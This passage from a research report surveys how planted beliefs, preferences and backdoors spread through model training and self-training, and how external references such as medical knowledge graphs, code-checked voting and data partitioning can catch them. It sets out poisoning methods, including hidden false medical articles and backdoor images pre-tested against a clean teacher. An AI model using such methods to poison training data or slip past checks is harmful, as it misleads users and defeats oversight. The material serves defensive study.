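| Data order, not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect does not require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. Sharing only the starting parameters is much less effective than sharing the same pretrained model.

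*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted preference could pass between model families in ordinary answers, even after extensive filtering of the data. This may be a different process, in which the preference passes through the meaning of the text. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading. Any model that understands the language can pick up such traces.

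Self-training usually meets the shared-base condition. When a developer fine-tunes a model on its own text, the teacher and student start as the same model. The condition also holds if the developer restarts from the pretrained model each round, because the teacher came from that model too. If the developer instead pretrains a successor from scratch, the condition does not hold, and a planted belief would have to pass mainly through the visible content of the text.

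If a false belief was planted during pretraining and the student shares the teacher's base model, the student already has the belief before it trains on the teacher's text, so nothing needs to be transmitted. Hidden transmission matters more for anything the teacher acquired later, such as a habit it developed during reinforcement learning.

A judge can also transmit a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge that favoured one animal. The judge was a copy of the student's base model. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved measurably towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge favoured another. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by a few percent. The researchers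 detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, but a model that scores its own answers is always a judge from the same family.

### What happens over many rounds

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to mention owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next. When asked to choose an animal, the first fine-tuned model always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

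If every step had lost as large a share as the first, only about 0.3% would have remained. After the first step, each generation kept on average roughly 90% of the previous generation's rate. These figures come from three chains. The researchers selected two of them because their teachers produced many usable number sequences, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

A model could also have the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted toward the original teacher's. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect weakened or vanished when the test instructions differed from those used in training. A developer who tests a model under one set of instructions may therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

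In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as superstitious optimism, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They then repeatedly trained models on text from the previous generation, in which the traits could appear openly. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. The text usually became less coherent as the trait grew.

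Preference training, by contrast, made the traits grow under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest model, and the answers stayed fairly coherent. The researchers rewarded the latest model's answers over the original model's, as might happen if users kept preferring newer versions. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the growth almost disappeared.

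Roe and colleagues explain that each round of imitation loses a little of the trait, while this kind of preference training keeps pushing the model away from the original. They recommend limiting the number of rounds that build on one another. That would slow the growth of a belief planted in pretraining but would not remove the belief.

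## Checking against an independent external reference

A model that holds a planted belief can approve it in every round of self-training. An external reference is a source of judgment whose errors do not come from the model it checks, such as a curated database, an executed program or a model trained on different data. Medicine is a good field for testing external references, because false medical claims can injure people and large curated databases already exist.

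### False medical claims in pretraining data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (January 2025), Alber and colleagues worked with the Pile, a public training collection, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the collection's documents concerned these topics, according to TechSpot. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) notes that roughly 27% of the Pile's medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources.

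The researchers replaced 0.5 or 1% of the text about one of the three fields with convincing but false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered data made more false statements about the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects, so testing only the planted claims would have understated the damage.

The team then lowered the poisoning rate in steps to 0.001% of the training data. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, reports that this was one million of 100 billion tokens, spread across 2,000 articles. That is a little over twice as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant gibberish. At that rate, reviewers still found false information in more than 7% of the model's answers, and Artsi and colleagues report that harmful answers increased by 4.8%.

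Artsi and colleagues do not say whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points. If the two figures count the same errors, a rise of 4.8 points would mean that the planted text caused most of them. A relative increase of 4.8% would mean that a clean model already got nearly 7% of its answers wrong and that poisoning added about a third of a percentage point.

TechSpot reports that instruction tuning and carefully worded prompts did not undo the damage. The researchers estimated that the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that an attacker must supply a fixed share of the data. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did for backdoors, the attack would need fewer articles.

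NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, describes false articles hidden in a web page's code, where a crawler can collect them but a human visitor does not see them. It also describes the experiment as an attack on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which is misleading because the researchers altered copies of the Pile, and the Llama 2 figure is a projection.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. Such tests cover a wide range of knowledge, so few questions are likely to touch a planted claim. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

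In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing models on complex cases, where they expect faulty reasoning to show. That may work for a shallow belief, but the models that Slocum and colleagues trained reasoned fluently from their planted claims, so an examiner would still need to know the right answer from another source.

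### Matching answers to a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entries, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". Alber and colleagues built a program that recognises medical terms in a model's answer and compares them with a validated graph. According to NYU Langone, the program works with any language model and runs almost in real time on ordinary hardware.

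It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall), and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Artsi and colleagues report a precision of 81.3%, but their combined score implies 80.3%.

That proportion would be much higher where harmful passages are rare. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and only 1% harmful passages, it would flag about 25 harmless passages for every harmful one it caught. A developer filtering web text might accept losing those harmless passages because there is plenty of text, but a doctor who saw that many false warnings would probably start to ignore them.

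Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well such checks agree with doctors in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o splits an answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough", "is a symptom of" and "bronchiectasis" (a lung disease).
2. A program matches the subject and object to entries in the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and contains 3.4 million concepts.
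3. The program finds the shortest path between the two entries in the graph.
4. It scores each claim by its path and averages the scores over the whole answer.

For a claim t with relation r, and a path p that passes through entries e₁ to eₖ along relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, the score is

W(p, t) = S(p, t) / [Σ e^(100·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r)].

The sum covers the entries between the two ends. S is the average similarity in meaning between the path's relations and r, PR measures how central an entry is in the graph, and u measures how closely two relations are associated. Long paths and paths through very general entries therefore count as weaker evidence. S is needed because a drug can link directly both to a disease it treats and to one that makes it dangerous.

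Twenty British clinicians rated answers, some official and some written by language models, to 16 medical questions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.696 with the graph scores, compared with 0.081 for a common measure that counts words shared with a reference answer. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed explanation. The method identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. It works better for choosing which claims a reviewer should check, since the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores 83.6% of the time.

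Another result bears more directly on planted beliefs because it shows that an outside score can catch errors the model makes confidently. Withholding the answers with the lowest graph scores improved GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions more than withholding the answers it was least sure of. However, Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary errors, not planted ones.

The method also depends heavily on the graph. It excludes any claim whose subject or object has no matching entry. Performance fell when the researchers removed a random fifth of the entries, and also when they added random false links.

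### Votes weighted by executed code

When a problem's answer can be calculated, running a program can provide outside evidence. Liao and colleagues added this check to TTRL, a method in which a model trains on its own majority answer. A language model reads the problem and each proposed solution, then writes a short program to calculate the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as ω votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

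With ω set to 5, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 20.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% for plain voting. Weighted voting did better in all 15 combinations of model and mathematics test. The gain was largest on the logic puzzles where plain voting had done harm. With a logic solver as the checking tool, accuracy on those puzzles rose from 52.1% to 78.5%.

Verification changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. On the AIME, wrong majorities are far more common than that. In the run by Zuo and colleagues, which used a larger model, 63% of the labels at the start came from wrong majorities. If the share was similar here, verification left most wrong majorities in place, and the improvement came from correcting a small number of them.

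The table shows accuracy on the AIME when the model wrote the checking programs itself and when a separate model wrote them.

| Model in training | Plain voting | Model writes its own checks | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

Two of the three models gained nearly as much from their own checks. Many mathematical errors are slips in calculation, which running a program can catch no matter who wrote it. But if the program repeats a misunderstanding, running it won't reveal the error, as Chauhan and colleagues showed with their example of misreading "at most".

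When Liao and colleagues used a very weak verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy over the three tests fell from 15.7% under plain voting to 14.3%. The verifier's programs often just printed the answer they were supposed to check, without calculating anything.

Suppose 40 samples give a planted answer and 20 give the true answer, and each verified sample counts as five.

| Check | Planted answers verified | True answers verified | Votes for planted / true |
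|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 40 / 20 |
| Independent | 4 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 56 / 80 |
| Shares the planted error | 35 of 40 | 2 of 20 | 180 / 28 |

The independent check reverses the result, while the check that shares the error greatly widens the planted answer's lead. Even a perfect check can overturn the planted answer's majority only if the true answer has more than a fifth as many samples. If a model gives the planted answer 58 times and the true one 3 times, verification raises the true answer to only 15 votes, so the planted answer still wins.

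Counting only verified answers would solve that problem, but Liao and colleagues found it less reliable. Their usual verifier was right about 73% of the time, so a strict rule would discard many correct answers.

### What makes a reference independent

A reference is useful against a planted claim if it can be right when the model is wrong. Rajput and colleagues found that using another developer's model does not guarantee this. Two developers may, for example, train on copies of the same web pages.

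A model whose training data ended before a propaganda campaign began can serve as an independent reference because it cannot have learned the campaign's claims, though it also lacks information about later events. A curated database can also be independent if its maintainers do not take their facts from the poisoned pages.

The steps of the check matter as well as the final source. Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract claims, so any claim that GPT-4o leaves out never reaches the graph. In tool-verified voting, the program may depend on the model even though the computer's arithmetic does not.

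Suppose two checkers accept shares β₁ and β₂ of all false claims. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that gets past both is

β₁β₂ + ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁)β₂(1 − β₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of false claims get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and with a correlation of 1 the second checker adds nothing. Goh and colleagues recommend several layers of security for hospital systems, so that the failure of one does not compromise the rest. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

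In the earlier example, the model's biased filter keeps 90% of the false documents on a subject and 30% of the true ones, which multiplies the odds that a document is false by 3. An independent check that keeps 10% of false documents and 90% of true ones multiplies those odds by 1/9. Using both multiplies the odds by 3 × 1/9, or one third. The table starts from 100 false and 900 true documents.

| Check after the biased filter | False / true documents left | False share | Combined effect on the odds |
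|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 270 | 25% | × 3 |
| Independent reference | 9 / 243 | 3.6% | × 1/3 |
| Reference that repeats the filter's verdicts | 90 / 270 | 25% | × 3 |
| Reference with the same belief but separate verdicts | 81 / 81 | 50% | × 9 |

The gain disappears if the reference has learned the same falsehood, and the collection even gets worse if the reference judges each document afresh.

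The keep rates are invented, but the assumed strength of the independent check is realistic for medical text. If half the passages in the test by Alber and colleagues were harmful, their program let through 8% of the harmful passages and 77% of the others, which would multiply the odds that a passage is harmful by a little less than 1/9. However, they tested it on model answers rather than on web pages for training, and a page contains many claims. If a check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, it will flag at least one claim on 64% of pages with 20 true claims. Removing only the flagged claims would then waste much less text than removing whole pages.

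### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer without a trusted database can try to create independence by dividing the training data. Levine and Feizi introduced the best-known method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2021. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, and the developer trains a separate classifier on each group. The final answer is the most common prediction among the classifiers.

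Each planted example enters only one group, so it can influence only one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, an attacker must change at least (n₁ − n₂)/2 votes to produce a tie. If the vote is 80 to 20, that takes at least 30 planted examples, however the attacker writes them. For a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the verdicts on at least half the test images against more than 500 planted images. For small colour photographs, the guarantee held against only nine planted images.

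Later researchers adapted the idea to text. *TextGuard* (Pei et al., 2024) splits each training sentence into parts and distributes them among the groups, so that most groups never contain a backdoor's trigger. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) applies a similar principle to retrieved documents. A model answers from each document separately, and the answers are then combined, which limits the influence of a few false documents. Neither method divides the pretraining data of a large language model. If all the voters start from one pretrained model that already holds a planted belief, dividing the later data will not make them independent.

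Dividing the pretraining data itself might stop some backdoors. If 250 planted documents were spread over ten groups, each group would contain about 25, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to plant their gibberish backdoor. However, the formal guarantee would not apply, because every group would contain poison. An attacker could also respond by planting ten times as many documents.

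Dividing pages into groups at random gives little protection against a false belief about an obscure subject. If 90% of the pages about a company repeat a planted claim, about 90% of the relevant pages in each group will too. Grouping pages by website could confine a campaign that uses only a few sites, but not one that posts comments on thousands of sites.

Training ten models, each on a tenth of the data, takes about as much computing power as training one model of the same size on all of it. But each model learns from far less text, and running all ten takes ten times as much computing power as running one. The method therefore seems better suited to the small classifiers that select training data than to the final model.

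### A clean teacher with poisoned examples

An unpoisoned reference can still accept poisoned data. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this with images in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. A student model learned to copy a clean teacher's classifications, and the attacker could only add images to the data.

In the main experiment, the attacker altered pictures of deer so slightly that they still looked like deer, but the teacher classified them as frogs. The attacker then added a small white square to one corner and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student learned to associate the square with frogs. The test used ordinary pictures of deer with only the square added.

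Six of the eleven ways of altering the pictures made the student label more than 90% of these deer as frogs, even when it learned only from the teacher's output. The student was about as accurate as usual on ordinary pictures. When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the deer pictures, the attack still worked about 75% of the time.

The clean teacher did protect the student from a simpler attack, in which the attacker added the square to ordinary deer pictures and labelled them as frogs. The teacher still classified these pictures as deer, so the more the student relied on the teacher, the less it learned the backdoor. When the student relied on the teacher entirely, the attack's success rate was close to zero.

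The stronger attack worked because the attacker could try each picture on the teacher before using it. Filtering the data with the teacher would not have removed these pictures, because the attacker had chosen ones that passed. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting examples whose classification changes after a small alteration, but did not test this. They studied only images, with a few pairs of classes. The same risk would arise in text if an attacker could submit drafts to the reference and publish only those it accepted.

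### Gaps, delays and altered references

Missing entries can cancel much of a reference's benefit. If the independent check in the filter example covers only half the documents, and the developer keeps the ones the check cannot judge, the collection has about 50 false and 257 true documents. The false share is then 16%, up from 10% at the start. With these keep rates, the check would have to cover about 77% of the documents to cancel the filter's bias.

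The developer could instead discard everything the reference cannot judge. This would bring the false share back to 3.6%, but it would also remove half the true documents that passed the filter. Those would probably include most of the true documents about new or obscure subjects, where planted claims are most likely to succeed.

An external reference can also cause errors when it is out of date. TechSpot notes that PubMed, a curated database of medical literature, still contains treatments that better evidence has since replaced. Checking claims against older literature could lead to an outdated treatment being approved and a correct new one being flagged.

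An attacker may also alter the reference. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tested whether models could tell genuine clinical guidelines from altered versions. In 5,332 of the tests, the alteration affected patient safety, for example by deleting an allergy warning or changing a dose, and the models chose the harmful version 56% of the time. The best model recognised 78.2% of all alterations but fewer than half of the missing warnings and wrong doses. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of outdated versions and 92.5% of invented citations, but it was no better than other models at spotting changes in meaning.

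A poisoned reference can be better than none, but it can leave a model worse off when the model already does well alone and has little to gain. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about one set of X-rays with 67.4% accuracy on its own and 89.6% with a clean reference collection. The most damaging attack on the collection reduced this to 77.9%. On multiple-choice questions about the same set, accuracy was 87.4% without a reference, 89.6% with a clean one and 85.9% with a poisoned one.

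Keeping a signed copy of a database and recording every change would make later tampering easier to detect, though it would not correct existing errors. Goh and colleagues recommend similar records for training data, including where each collection came from and how developers filtered it. They consider it impractical for experts to read entire training collections, but records of origin can help experts decide what to read.

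### Claims and behaviours that a reference cannot test

Programs can check a calculation or whether software passes a test, but not whether a politician acted in bad faith or a printer is a good purchase. Even a factual claim may have no suitable reference if it concerns a private meeting or a recent local event. A planted preference for one company over another would pass most factual checks, because a favourable review may contain no false statement.

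Backdoors are even harder to find this way, because a checker sees only the text it is given. A checker reading the ordinary output of the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained would almost never see the planted command. Number sequences that pass on a preference for owls contain no claim to look up. Finding such behaviour requires testing the trained model with inputs that might activate it, as well as checking the training text.

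Developers could measure some of a reference's blind spots by planting harmless test claims on both well-covered and obscure subjects and counting how many the reference catches. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar method for backdoors.
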